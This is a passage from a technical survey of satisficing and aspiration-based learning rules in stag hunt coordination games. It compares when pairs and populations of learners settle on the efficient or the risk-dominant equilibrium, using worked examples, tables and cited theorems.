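| Payoff to the agent still on hare | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Condition (c) | Holds | Fails | Fails |

The guarantee therefore covers only Game A. Chasparis and colleagues mention that one could count both equilibria of Game A as desired, in which case condition (c) holds automatically. But a guarantee for that choice would establish only that the agents coordinate, not whether they hunt stag or hare.

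The dividing line is the same as in the tremble count under fixed aspirations, where a partner's switch to stag had to hurt the hare hunter. However, the theorem shows only that its conditions are sufficient. Games B and C differ when aspirations move. The results below for these two games are derived from the algorithm and are not part of the published theorems.

In Game C, a hare hunter whose partner tries stag gets 3.5 and begins to expect more than 3. When the partner returns to hare, the payoff of 3 slightly disappoints the hare hunter, and it may disappoint the partner too if the partner's aspirations are still above 3 after the tremble. If both then try stag in the same round, they share it and stay. At a step size of 0.01, the chance of this is well under one in a thousand per tremble, and pairs leave both-stag far more easily. But as updating slows, the two agents stay dissatisfied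 together for longer, while departures from both-stag almost never last. With slow enough updating, both-stag therefore wins in Game C as well. The same route exists in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a defector also earns more when its partner starts to cooperate. This may help explain why the result of Karandikar and colleagues extends to that game, even though a partner's switch does not harm a defector there.

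The route does not exist in Game B. The hare hunter gets 3 whatever its partner does, so its aspiration level stays at 3 and it never has a reason to switch. One tremble can lead the pair away from both-hare only if the lone stag hunter keeps hunting stag until its aspiration level falls to about 0. A later tremble might then lead the hare hunter to switch to stag. With a step size of 0.01 and c at 0.2, the chance that the lone stag hunter persists that long is less than one in 10³¹. A pair that has left both-stag settles on both-hare about one time in five. Slower updating makes both events rarer, but the lone stag hunter's persistence becomes rarer much faster. In the theorem's order of limits, agents with these settings therefore spend almost all their time on hare in the textbook stag hunt.

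That conclusion depends on trembles being so rare that they never overlap. If the step size instead shrinks in proportion to the tremble probability, each agent's disturbance lasts about as long as the wait for the next one. Both agents are then often dissatisfied with hare at the same time and can find the stag together, so both-stag prevails in Game B when updating is slow. Anyone who uses the algorithm on such a game therefore has to choose the step size and tremble probability together.

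### Simulated networks, channels and bargains

Chasparis and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network formation problem. Each of six nodes has two neighbours and chooses whether to form a link with one, both or neither. A node earns 1 for every other node from which a path of links leads to it, and loses 1/8 for each link it forms. The best network is a ring in which every node forms one link, all in the same direction. Each node is then reachable from the other five and forms only one link, so it earns 5 − 1/8 = 4.875.

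With the settings in the parameter table, the share of time the nodes spent in such a ring approached one, and their aspiration levels converged to 4.875. Some nodes can also earn 4.875 outside the ring, so the game is not strict and the simulation goes somewhat beyond the theorem. The tremble probability also equals the step size, although in the theorem trembles vanish first.

However, this game is a less demanding test than a stag hunt. Another of its equilibria is a line of nodes with links running in both directions. The two end nodes earn 4.875, and the four inner nodes, which each pay for a second link, earn 4.75. A node gives up at most 0.125 by settling for this equilibrium, whereas two agents on hare in Game A each give up a quarter of what they could earn. The paper also plots one typical run and does not report how results vary across runs.

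In a second simulation, two users shared a communication channel, and each could choose among four power levels. The user with the higher power gets through, and if both use the same power, their transmissions collide. Several outcomes are efficient, and the users disagree about which is best. Chasparis and colleagues proved that in such games, under the same limits and with small enough trembles, all users succeed equally often and collisions become negligible. In the simulation, with both the step size and the tremble probability at 0.001, each user's share of successes approached one half.

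Conflicts of this sort also show how updating speed affects an individual. *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) applies the rule of Karandikar and colleagues to a small bargaining game. A proposer can offer an equal split, which gives each player 2, or make a low offer. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets 3 and the responder 1. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Napel proved that the long-run probability of rejection goes to zero as trembles vanish and updating slows, although the proof reuses the step that Chasparis and colleagues later had to repair.

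In Napel's main simulation, updating was fast, with a step size of 0.2, and each player's aspirations trembled in one round out of 20. Rejected offers still took up only 1.5 percent of rounds. That is much better than the table for Game A would suggest, but the bargaining game is also easier, because either player can end a run of rejections alone, the responder by accepting or the proposer by offering more, while two hare hunters must both switch to stag.

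Napel also varied one player's updating speed at a time and found that the slower player earned more on average. When no outcome can satisfy both players, the one whose aspirations fall more slowly holds out longer, and the other tends to give in. Two stag hunters agree on the best outcome, and slow updating helps both of them. However, Roy (2023), in *When Aspiring and Rational Agents Strive to Coordinate*, found that a satisficer paired with an optimiser who makes small mistakes does better with fast-moving aspirations.

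### Waiting for the right tremble

Suppose two agents in Game A start on hare, with a step size of 0.01, trembles of at most 0.05 and a tremble probability of one in a thousand. A tremble occurs about every 500 rounds. Half of the trembles lower the aspiration level and change nothing, and many of the others are too small to have an effect. Overall, about one tremble in 38 moves the pair to both-stag, so the agents hunt hare for around 19,000 rounds before switching. They then hunt stag for about 54,000 rounds on average before a disturbance sends them back.

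With a step size of 0.001, both-stag would last practically forever, but the theorem then requires rarer trembles. If each agent trembles once in 10,000 rounds, the pair would still stay on hare for only about 35,000 rounds. Trembles come ten times less often, but each is several times more likely to succeed because the dissatisfaction lasts longer.

These waits are short compared with those in the best-reply models. One tremble is enough, so making trembles ten times rarer makes the wait about ten times longer. The ten best-reply learners in Game A need six simultaneous mistakes to leave hare, so making mistakes ten times rarer makes their wait a million times longer. A wireless node that adjusts its links many times a second could play 19,000 rounds within an hour. Two people in a laboratory, who may play a few dozen rounds, would almost certainly end at whichever equilibrium they reached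 first.

Larger groups may take much longer to reach the efficient outcome. In the proof of the efficiency theorem, one tremble leads agents to leave the inefficient equilibrium one by one until all are dissatisfied, and then they all switch to the efficient actions in the same round. With c at 0.2 and payoff losses like those in Game A, the proof's lower bound on the chance of that last step falls by at least a factor of ten with each added agent. The true chance may be higher, because agents can also reach the efficient outcome in stages, but the theorem puts no useful limit on how long a large group might keep playing hare.

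## Learners that keep a separate score for each action

The result for Game A reverses if players compare their two actions instead of comparing each payoff with an aspiration level. Fujiyama (2007), in *Updating Valuations and Stochastic Dynamics on Coordination*, studied two players who each keep separate running valuations of stag and hare and play whichever they value more. When trembles are rare, these players play the risk-dominant equilibrium almost all the time, which in Game A is both-hare.

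### The rule and the theorem

Payoffs and valuations in the model are positive whole numbers. In each round, a player does the following:

1. It picks the action with the higher valuation, or either one at random if the two are equal.
2. With a small probability ε, it trembles and plays the other action instead.
3. It compares its payoff with its valuation of the action it has just played. It raises that valuation by 1 if the payoff was higher, lowers it by 1 if the payoff was lower, and leaves it alone if they were equal. The valuation of the other action stays where it was.

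A payoff that falls short by 4 lowers the valuation no more than one that falls short by 1. The player has to remember only two numbers, and Fujiyama considers the rule suited to situations that are neither very complex nor very important.

The payoffs are a for a shared stag, b when both hunt hare, c for hare against stag, and d for stag alone. The theorem assumes that a > c and b > d, so both-stag and both-hare are equilibria. It also assumes that a > b, so both-stag pays more, and that a + d < b + c, so hare is risk-dominant. The pair settles on one of the two equilibria without trembles, but with them, the share of time it spends on both-hare approaches 100 percent as ε goes to zero. This limit is the same whatever valuations the players start with, even if they initially value stag highly.

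The condition for risk dominance can also be written as a − c < b − d, which compares the losses from deviating alone. In this model, the same two differences are the amounts by which valuations must change before the players switch actions.

### Counting trembles in Game A

Game A contains a payoff of 0, so we add 1 to every payoff to fit the model. Two stag hunters now get 5 each, and two hare hunters get 4 each. If one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets 1 and the hare hunter gets 3.

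Suppose both players are hunting stag, which they value at 5, and value hare at 3. If player 2 trembles to hare, player 1 gets only 1 and lowers its valuation of stag to 4. That is still above 3, so player 1 hunts stag again, and one shared stag restores the valuation to 5. But if player 2 trembles twice in a row, player 1 values stag and hare equally, and both players can end up hunting hare without any further trembles.

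| What happens | Player 1's valuations (stag, hare) | Player 2's valuations (stag, hare) |
|---|---|---|
| Both have been hunting stag | 5, 3 | 5, 3 |
| Player 2 trembles to hare | 4, 3 | 5, 3 |
| Player 2 trembles to hare again | 3, 3 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 breaks its tie in favour of hare, while player 2 hunts stag | 3, 3 | 4, 3 |
| The same thing happens again | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Both break their ties in favour of hare | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

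Returning to stag is harder than leaving it. A player who trembles to stag alone gets 1, which lowers its valuation of stag from 3 to 2, and a second lone attempt lowers it to 1. The valuation rises only when both players hunt stag in the same round. Once both value stag at 1, they have to tremble together in three separate rounds to raise it to 4, level with hare. That takes six trembles, compared with two to move from stag to hare. Two trembles would also be enough to leave hare while both players still value stag at 3, but lone attempts nearly always lower that valuation first.

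The six trembles don't have to come in quick succession, because the pair can rest with stag valued at 2 or 3. But a lone attempt at stag during that time undoes some of the progress. If ε is one in a hundred and players break ties with a fair coin, these rules imply that a pair takes about 27,000 rounds on average to leave both-stag for both-hare, and more than 500 million to return. Making trembles ten times rarer multiplies the first wait by a hundred and the second by ten thousand.

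The earlier rules favoured stag in Game A because a partner's switch to stag lowered the hare hunter's payoff, and the hare hunter then tried something else. The switch still lowers that payoff here, from 4 to 3. But the hare hunter's valuation of hare cannot fall below 3, so a hare hunter who values stag at 1 or 2 has no reason to switch.

The imbalance is larger in Game B, where the hare hunter's payoff doesn't drop at all. Fujiyama's proof doesn't cover this case, but by the same count, it takes one tremble to leave both-stag and six to leave both-hare.

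### Scores measured against an aspiration level

Learners that keep a separate score for each action can still coordinate on stag rather than hare. Pazgal's satisficers keep such scores, and they reach the efficient outcome when their initial aspirations are high enough. The players in Kim (1999), *Satisficing and optimality in 2×2 common interest games*, also keep a score for each action.

Both models use case-based decision theory, in which people judge an action by its past results. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) gives the version for a choice that someone faces repeatedly. To score an action, the person subtracts their current aspiration level from each payoff the action has given them, then adds up the results. An untried action scores 0, and the person always picks the action with the highest score.

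Suppose two such players in the original Game A aspire to 3.8, and their aspirations move so slowly that we can treat them as fixed. When both hunt stag, each player's score for stag rises by 0.2. When both hunt hare, each player's score for hare falls by 0.8. When only one hunts stag, that player's score for stag falls by 3.8 and the other player's score for hare falls by 1.8.

Suppose player 1 begins with stag and player 2 with hare. Both are disappointed and try the action they have not used yet, which disappoints them again. After two rounds, each has a score of −3.8 for stag and −1.8 for hare. Hare now has the higher score, so they hunt hare together for three rounds, until its score falls to −4.2. In round 6, both return to stag. From then on, the score of stag rises every round and the score of hare does not change, so they keep hunting stag unless something disturbs them.

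The same players would also switch to stag in the other two games, in round 7 in Game B and round 8 in Game C. The score for hare has to fall further in these games because hunting hare against a stag hunter is less disappointing. Both players switch in the same round because their histories mirror each other. Players with different histories can fail to hunt stag in the same round for some time.

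Kim proved that the efficient outcome is the only long-run outcome if initial aspirations are close enough to the efficient payoff and adjust slowly enough. In coordination games, players take longer to lock into that outcome when payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict more strongly, which fits the order of the three examples. In Pazgal's model, as Fujiyama describes it, a player's aspiration level moves towards the highest payoff they have ever received, so after a single shared stag in Game A it will always move towards at least 4. Pazgal's theorem relies on particular assumptions about trembles, but the simulations suggest that the result does not depend much on how they work.

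Both results depend on high initial aspirations. If the two players in Game A started with an aspiration of 2.5 and both happened to hunt hare in the first round, hare would score 0.5 and stag 0, so they would have no reason to try stag.

Gilboa and Schmeidler studied two remedies for low aspirations in the simpler case of one person choosing among options whose payoffs have fixed odds. If the initial aspiration level is high enough, the person tries every option and settles on the best one with a probability as close to one as desired, but the level required depends on the options. Raising the aspiration level above the best average payoff so far, repeatedly but less and less often, works from any starting level. Neither guarantee carries over directly to a stag hunt, where the payoff from hunting stag depends on what the partner does at the time.

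These players also re-evaluate old payoffs whenever the aspiration level changes. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that if each payoff kept its original score, a very high initial aspiration level could give the best option such a bad record that the person never chose it again. Something close to this happens to stag in Fujiyama's model, where a few lone attempts lower its valuation and only another successful joint hunt can raise it.

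### Whether the player remembers the good outcome

Fujiyama attributes the difference to the number of reference points. Under a single aspiration level, a player that has shared a stag keeps expecting about the same payoff, so the payoff from hare falls short. Under Fujiyama's rule, a player compares hare with its valuation of stag, and that valuation cannot stay high.

The tremble count supports this. A player leaves stag only when it values stag no more than hare, so by the time it switches, its value for stag no longer reflects the payoff from a shared stag. In the table above, that value has fallen from 5 to 3 by then, and it does not recover while the player hunts hare. By contrast, an agent with a slowly moving aspiration level still expects nearly 4 just after it leaves stag in the original Game A.

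Counting reference points is slightly misleading, however, because Pazgal's and Kim's players also keep two scores. They differ in having a standard that applies to both actions and does not drop sharply when stag fails. A player with such a standard can become dissatisfied with hare even while stag has a poor record, whereas a player without one keeps choosing hare as long as it scores higher than stag.

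Fujiyama uses a fixed step of 1 and lists steps that depend on the size of the surprise as an open extension. Hare also wins at the opposite extreme, where a player's valuation of each action is simply the last payoff it got from that action. In all three games, one tremble is then enough to end both-stag. The player left alone on stag gets 0 and switches to hare, and when its partner returns to stag, the partner also gets 0 and switches to hare. To leave both-hare, the two players must tremble in the same round. Hare would win even if a shared stag in Game C paid 7, which would make stag risk-dominant. The fixed step explains why Fujiyama's result follows risk dominance, but stag is at a disadvantage because players judge it by its own latest failures.

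Related learners, called learning automata, keep a probability for each action and raise it when the action yields a high payoff. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) reports that when such learners have no aspiration level and sometimes act at random, the risk-dominant equilibrium of a stag hunt may prevail in the long run. It attributes this to the loss a player takes when its partner deviates.

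### Where trembles enter

Another difference is that Fujiyama's players tremble in their actions, whereas Karandikar and colleagues randomly perturb the aspiration level. This seems unlikely to explain the reversal, because Pazgal's players also tremble in their actions and still reach the efficient outcome.

A more direct check takes the aspiration rule from the previous section and applies its trembles to actions instead of aspirations. The results are derived from that modified rule, with the other settings unchanged, and are not a published theorem. They assume that updating is slow and that trembles are too rare to overlap.

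| Where trembles enter | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration levels | Both-stag | Both-hare | Both-stag |
| Actions (derived) | Both-stag | Both-hare | Both-hare |

In Game A, the change does not affect the outcome. A hare hunter that tries stag by accident has the same one-in-seven chance of ending up sharing it as one that tries it out of dissatisfaction. Fujiyama's opposite result for this game must therefore come from the valuations.

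In Game C, however, some of the contrast between the published results does depend on where the trembles enter. When two agents have hunted hare for a long time, their aspirations add up to 6. If one trembles to stag, the pair earns only 3.5 between them, and the sum falls below 6. It cannot rise above 6 until they share a stag, so until then they cannot both expect more than 3 from hare. They would switch to stag together only if both were dissatisfied with hare, and while only one of them hunts stag, the other gets 3.5 and stays with hare. The only other way out is for the lone stag hunter to persist until it accepts a payoff of 0, which is as improbable as in Game B. A random rise in one agent's aspiration level avoids the limit of 6 because it raises the sum directly.

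The agents in Cho and Matsui's *Learning aspiration in repeated games* (2005) repeat an action if its payoff exceeds the average of their past payoffs, and otherwise switch with some probability. Fujiyama reports that their trembles are also in actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperate in the limit only if the gain from defecting against a cooperator is modest. This partly resembles the difference between Games A and C, where stag persists under trembles in actions only if hare's payoff against a stag hunter is low.

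### Choosing the replacement

Fujiyama also notes that the models differ in how a dissatisfied player picks its next action. Karandikar and colleagues let it choose at random, while Pazgal and Kim let it use its scores. This difference can hardly matter by itself in a stag hunt, because a player leaving hare can only switch to stag, but the timing of the switch does matter.

Yi's work with Rajiv Sarin supports this for games with more actions. In one version of their model, players remember the latest valuation of every action and tend to switch to the one they value most. The long-run results are the same as when players remember only the valuation of their current action. In both versions, a satisficing level still determines when a player leaves an action.

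That satisficing level is an intermediate case. Yi interprets it as the payoff a player expects from its best alternative, which is close to the role of the other action's valuation in Fujiyama's model. But Yi's players do not tie it to any particular action's record. They lower it when their current action disappoints them, and trembles also move it towards the current action's valuation. The outcome in the stag hunt is also intermediate, since either equilibrium can last.

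## Large populations that meet at random and copy one another

In a large population where agents keep meeting new partners, one agent's switch to stag barely changes anyone else's average payoff, so it cannot lead the others away from hare the way it can when two players play Game A. Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, showed that satisficers in such a population can still end up hunting stag. Their agents decide whether to keep a strategy by comparing its payoff with a fixed aspiration level, but they usually choose a new one by copying another agent.

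### From payoffs to abandonment

Agents meet so many random partners between revisions that their average payoffs reflect the whole population. When a share k of the population hunts stag, stag earns 4k on average in Games A, B and C, and hare earns hk + 3(1 − k), where h is the payoff to hare against stag. Each agent's average also includes a random amount R, which varies between agents and over time.

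Now and then an agent reconsiders its strategy. It abandons the strategy if π + R is below Δ, where π is the strategy's expected payoff, R is a random term and Δ is the agent's aspiration level. This happens when R is below Δ − π, so if F(z) is the probability that R is below z, the agent abandons the strategy with probability F(Δ − π). For example, if R is equally likely to fall anywhere between −4 and 4, then F(z) = (z + 4)/8. An agent that aspires to 3 then has a 3/8 chance of abandoning a strategy with an expected payoff of 4, and a 7/8 chance of abandoning one with an expected payoff of 0.

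The agent then copies the strategy of a randomly chosen member of the population. With a small probability λ, a mutation makes the agent adopt the opposite strategy instead. Mutations are the trembles of this model. When everyone hunts hare, a dissatisfied agent can only copy hare hunters, so everyone keeps hunting hare until a mutation occurs.

Copying also makes the long-run outcome easier to calculate. The number of stag hunters rises by one when a hare hunter abandons hare and picks a stag hunter to copy, and it falls by one in the reverse case. Mutations aside, a random draw is equally likely to produce either pairing, so the balance depends only on which strategy agents abandon more readily. Let H(k) and S(k) be the probabilities of abandoning hare and stag when a share k hunts stag. In the long run, a large population spends about H(k)/S(k) times as long with one extra stag hunter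 as without. Multiplying these ratios along the whole path from all-hare to all-stag gives the time on stag relative to the time on hare. For N agents it is roughly e^(NG), where

G = ∫₀¹ [ln H(k) − ln S(k)] dk.

A large population therefore spends nearly all its time on stag if G is positive, and on hare if G is negative.

Binmore and Samuelson first let time go to infinity, then shorten the periods until agents revise one at a time, then let the population grow without bound, and finally let the mutation rate go to zero. If the population went to infinity before time did, the random shocks would average out, and the population would stay near whichever equilibrium its starting point led to. The order of the last two limits makes no difference in a stag hunt.

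### The fitness game

In biology, a strategy spreads according to its fitness, which need not be proportional to the food or money it brings in. In this model, a strategy's fitness depends on the probability that a player abandons it. Binmore and Samuelson call the table of these probabilities the fitness game, in which lower numbers are better. Their example is a stag hunt in which hare has a payoff of only 1.2 against stag and R is spread evenly between −4 and 4.

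| Own choice and partner's choice | Payoff | Probability of abandonment, aspiration 3 | Probability of abandonment, aspiration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag against stag | 4 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Stag against hare | 0 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Hare against stag | 1.2 | 0.725 | 0.85 |
| Hare against hare | 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Hare is narrowly risk-dominant here, earning 2.1 against a 50-50 partner while stag earns 2. With an aspiration level of 3, the population nevertheless selects stag, because each additional agent multiplies the ratio of time spent on stag to time spent on hare by about 1.0022. With an aspiration level of 4, the factor is 0.9985 and the population selects hare. Both factors are close to 1, so even a population of 1,000 would spend only about nine times as long on stag as on hare at an aspiration level of 3, and about a fifth as long at 4.

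The higher aspiration level works against stag because the outcome depends on how likely agents are to abandon one strategy relative to the other. When nearly everyone hunts stag, agents who aspire to 3 are 1.93 times as likely to abandon hare as to abandon stag. Among agents who aspire to 4, who are often dissatisfied with either strategy, that ratio falls to 1.7. When nearly everyone hunts hare, hare's advantage also shrinks, but by less.

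When agents play best replies and rarely make mistakes, only the number of mistakes needed to cross the threshold matters. Satisficers cross it step by step, so the strength of their preference for the prevailing strategy at each step also matters. Binmore and Samuelson illustrate this with a fitness game in which neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, but agents never abandon stag when everyone hunts it. Stag then gains a factor of 4/3 for every agent in the population. They also prove that an equilibrium that is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant always wins if log F is concave, as it is for uniform and normal noise.

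### Noise and aspirations in Games A, B and C

If uniform noise is wide enough to keep every abandonment probability strictly between zero and one, G is negative in all three games, so hare wins. Normally distributed noise gives stag a better chance. The results below come from evaluating G for these games and are not in the paper.

| Aspiration level | Standard deviation of the noise | Game A | Game B | Game C |
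|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | Hare | Hare | Hare |
| 3 | 1 | Stag | Hare | Hare |
| 3 | 0.25 | Stag | Stag | Hare |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | Stag | Stag | Stag |

In Game B, two fixed partners who aspire to 3 end up hunting hare, while a large population with the same aspiration level and little noise selects stag. When everyone hunts hare, each agent's average payoff equals its aspiration, so the noise leaves it dissatisfied half the time. When everyone hunts stag, an agent abandons stag in only about 3 out of 100,000 revisions.

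The risk-dominant equilibrium is again selected when payoffs have little influence on behaviour. In the example with an aspiration level of 3, hare is selected if agents drop a strategy for reasons unrelated to the game in just one revision out of ten. Binmore and Samuelson prove that when such reasons are common enough, the equilibrium with the lower average probability of abandonment is selected. With uniform noise, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium of the original game. They conclude that risk dominance should prevail in relatively unimportant games. The risk-dominant equilibrium is also selected when the rule is close to one that abandons a strategy if and only if it is not a best reply.

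The payoffs matter differently here than for fixed pairs. If we hold constant the threshold share of stag hunters at which the two strategies earn the same, and the payoff they earn there, then lowering the payoff when both hunt hare favours stag, even though hare's payoff against stag has to rise to compensate. For a given threshold, stag therefore does best when hare pays more against stag than against hare, as in Game C, whereas this feature protected hare in fixed pairs. Binmore and Samuelson note that in seven of the eight games in Paul Straub's experiments, players mostly reached the risk-dominant equilibrium, and that the exception was the only game with this feature.

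### How long the population waits

A population of best-reply learners needs many simultaneous mistakes to leave an equilibrium. Satisficers who copy one another need only one mutation to introduce the missing strategy, after which noisy revisions can spread it through the population. Binmore and Samuelson give an example with 100 agents and a mutation rate of one in a thousand, in which one strategy becomes a best reply once 33 agents adopt it. The expected wait is about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods for best-reply learners and 300,000 for satisficers. Halving the mutation rate roughly doubles the satisficers' wait but multiplies the best-reply learners' wait by more than eight billion.

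Satisficers can still wait a very long time in absolute terms. After the first mutation, stag hunters are a small minority who abandon stag more readily than others abandon hare, so most attempts fail. For 100 agents in Game A with an aspiration level of 3, a noise standard deviation of 1 and the same mutation rate, the model implies a wait of more than a trillion revisions per agent before stag replaces hare. Best-reply learners would wait around 10¹⁵⁰ periods. A lower noise standard deviation strengthens the eventual preference for stag but makes escape from hare rarer.

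### Aspirations that evolve

A natural requirement is that the aspiration level equal what agents earn, as it did for Bendor and colleagues' pairs. In the example with a payoff of 1.2, neither equilibrium meets this requirement. Agents select stag and earn 4 if they aspire to 3, but select hare and earn 3 if they aspire to 4.

Binmore and Samuelson then let competition between agents set the aspiration level. Agents with different levels live in the same population, and levels that earn more spread. They prove that when noise has thin tails, as normal noise does, agents with lower aspirations always earn more. Take a population in Game A that almost always hunts hare, with a noise standard deviation of 1:

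| Aspiration level | Probability of abandoning hare, which earns 3 | Probability of abandoning stag, which earns 0 | First probability divided by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| −1 | 0.00003 | 0.16 | 0.0002 |

Agents with low aspirations are slow to abandon a bad strategy, but they abandon the good one far less often, so they spend more of their time on the good one. Each agent therefore gains by lowering its aspirations, even in a population that hunts stag, and aspirations keep falling. With normally distributed noise, the population always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium once aspirations are low enough. In Game A with a standard deviation of 1, it switches from selecting stag, the better equilibrium, to selecting hare when aspirations fall below about 2.65.

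This result depends on the noise distribution. Under the Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails make extreme shocks fairly common, lowering an already low aspiration level reduces an agent's earnings. Aspirations then settle at a finite level, and either equilibrium may survive. The proof also assumes that only the aspiration level evolves, while the noise and the rest of the learning rule stay fixed.

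### Switching without copying

Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, replaced copying with a rule based on aspirations. One randomly chosen agent at a time compares its average payoff π with a fixed aspiration level α and switches to the other action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ω(α − π))). The intensity of selection, ω, sets how strongly the gap between α and π affects this probability. When ω is zero, the agent switches with probability 1/2 regardless of its payoff.

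Their main result is for weak selection, where ω is close to zero. In two-player games, action 1 is then more common than action 2 in the long run if its two payoffs add up to more than those of action 2. In our stag hunts, stag is more common if 4 + 0 > h + 3, or h < 1, which is exactly when the threshold 3/(7 − h) is below one half. The condition therefore reduces to risk dominance, and hare is more common in Games A, B and C.

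The aspiration level drops out because raising it makes agents more likely to leave both actions by the same amount. When ω is small, payoffs hardly matter, and each agent hunts stag about half the time, independently of the others. Stag then earns 2 on average and hare earns (h + 3)/2. The probability of switching is about 1/2 + ω(α − π)/4, which gives a long-run share of stag hunters of about 1/2 − ω(h − 1)/16. At ω = 0.1, this is 49.4 percent in Game A, 48.8 percent in Game B and 48.4 percent in Game C. Risk dominance thus determines which action has a slight majority, but the population has not coordinated on either action.

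In games with more than two players, the condition for contributing to be more common than not contributing differs between satisficers and agents who copy more successful peers. Du and colleagues consider groups of ten in which contributions produce a return only if enough members contribute, in which case the total is multiplied by a factor r and shared among all ten. If at least seven must contribute, contributing is the more common choice among satisficers once r exceeds about 0.73, but among agents who copy only once r exceeds 3. Satisficers who act almost at random are usually in groups with about as many contributors as non-contributors, so payoffs in those groups affect their condition most. The condition for agents who copy gives equal weight to every possible number of contributors.

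Du and colleagues found in simulations of three group games that their condition remained a good guide when selection was stronger, but it can fail in a stag hunt. Suppose ten agents in Game A aspire to 3.5 and always switch when dissatisfied. Hare never satisfies them, and stag satisfies them only when at least nine of them hunt it. If they start on hare, they reach that point by chance after about 160 individual revisions on average, and then all of them hunt stag permanently. With 100 agents, 88 must hunt stag at the same time, which takes more than 10¹⁵ revisions. Until then the population stays near half stag and half hare, and both actions earn less than hare would if everyone hunted it.

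### Agents with different aspirations

The weak-selection result holds even when agents differ from one another. Wu and Zhou (2018) proved in *Individualised aspiration dynamics* that giving each agent its own aspiration level does not change which action is more common when agents play with their neighbours on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours. In *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021) extended this for two-player games to any network without isolated agents, even if some links matter more than others and each agent has its own switching rule. In all these cases the risk-dominant action is more common. When agents copy their neighbours instead, the outcome depends on the shape of the network and on which agents use which rule.

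Differences in switching rules can still change how common the action is. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2018) found in *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics* that, under weak selection, the share of a mixed population taking the action is the weighted average of the shares in populations that each use one of the rules. If half the agents use a rule that leads to 49 percent stag and half use one that leads to 47 percent, the mixed population hunts stag 48 percent of the time. For public goods games, where members contribute to a shared pot, the result also holds under stronger selection.

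Aspirations do affect which action is more common if they depend on the action an agent is currently using. Under the condition in Zhou and colleagues, stag is more common in Game A if agents' aspiration when hunting hare is more than 0.5 higher than their aspiration when hunting stag. The gap must exceed 1 in Game B and 1.25 in Game C. These thresholds equal how much more hare earns than stag against a partner who is equally likely to choose either, so the higher aspiration for hare has to outweigh its advantage in safety.

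Strong selection removes this robustness. Wu and Zhou describe a population in which some agents aspire to more than they can ever get and the rest to less than the worst payoff. The agents with high aspirations switch constantly and split evenly between the actions, while those with low aspirations never switch. The more common action therefore depends on how the agents with low aspirations started.

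### Partners who stay together

Dixon's *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2000) keeps the comparison with a wider population but drops random matching. It models an economy of many identical markets, each with its own fixed pair of firms. A firm keeps its strategy if its profit meets its aspiration level. Otherwise it experiments, trying each strategy with at least some minimum probability. In the long run, aspirations must be at least as high as average profit across the economy, because investors will not tolerate less. They must also be no higher than what two firms can each earn under the best joint strategy.

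Dixon proved that once any positive share of pairs uses that best joint strategy, the share eventually approaches 100 percent. The theorem requires that partners can split the highest combined payoff equally, as they can in Games A, B and C. In the stag hunt, this means almost every pair ends up hunting stag.

Suppose that in Game B, 10 percent of pairs hunt stag together and the rest hunt hare together. Suppose also that everyone aspires to the current average and that dissatisfied agents choose either action with equal probability. The average is 3.1, so all the hare hunters are dissatisfied. In the next round, a quarter of the hare-hunting pairs switch to stag together, which raises the share of stag-hunting pairs to 32.5 percent. Half of the hare-hunting pairs become mismatched, with one partner choosing each action, and the average falls to 2.65. Hare hunters are now satisfied for a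 while, and the mismatched pairs gradually return to hare. But the stag-hunting pairs keep hunting stag, so by the third round the average is above 3 again and the hare hunters go back to choosing at random. After six rounds, 62 percent of pairs hunt stag together.

To see the effect of stable partnerships, we can keep these rules but give everyone a new partner each round. In Game B, a stag hunter who has just shared a stag may now meet a hare hunter, get nothing and give up. The population moves to all-stag only if more than 75 percent already hunt stag, the same threshold as for best-reply learners. The figures below follow from these rules for a very large population.

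| Starting point from which the population reaches all-stag | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners | Any share of pairs hunting stag together | Any share of pairs hunting stag together | Any share of pairs hunting stag together |
| New partners every round | More than 80 percent hunting stag | More than 75 percent hunting stag | More than about 88 percent hunting stag |

Below these shares, random matching leads everyone to hunt hare in Games B and C, while in Game A the share of stag hunters does not change. Dixon draws a similar contrast with Palomino and Vega-Redondo's work on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their agents also aspire to something close to the population average but meet at random, and for certain parameter values a positive share of them cooperates in the long run, whereas nearly everyone cooperates when partners are fixed.

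Fixed partners alone are not enough to move a population from hare to stag. If every pair hunts hare, the average payoff is 3, so everyone is satisfied and no one experiments. Dissatisfied agents must also be willing to try strategies other than their best reply, because two hare hunters who considered only best replies would keep hunting hare.

The partners' payoffs must be nearly equal too. If a shared stag gave one partner 4 and the other 3.5, the average in an all-stag economy would be 3.75, and the second partner would keep experimenting. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where one firm in each market is less efficient, Dixon restores lasting cooperation by letting that firm aspire to somewhat less than the average. Cooperation then spreads from most starting points, but if average profits begin low enough, pairs that defect are satisfied and keep defecting.

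## Learning when an agent sees only its own payoffs

Agents can learn to hunt stag even if they see only their own payoffs. They don't need to know the average profit across the economy, as Dixon's firms do, or see what others do, as agents who copy one another must. In *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, Pradelski and Young (2010) proved that one rule for such agents selects both-stag in games like A and C. Stimpson and Goodrich (2003) proposed a simpler rule in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*. It can reach both-stag in all three games, but only if the agents' initial aspirations are high enough.

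### What the agents cannot see

The agents here know which actions they can take and observe their own payoffs without measurement error. They do not have the payoff table or the record of others' actions that a best-reply learner uses. They also cannot see what others earn, and may not even know that other agents exist. Pradelski and Young call a learning rule for such agents completely uncoupled.

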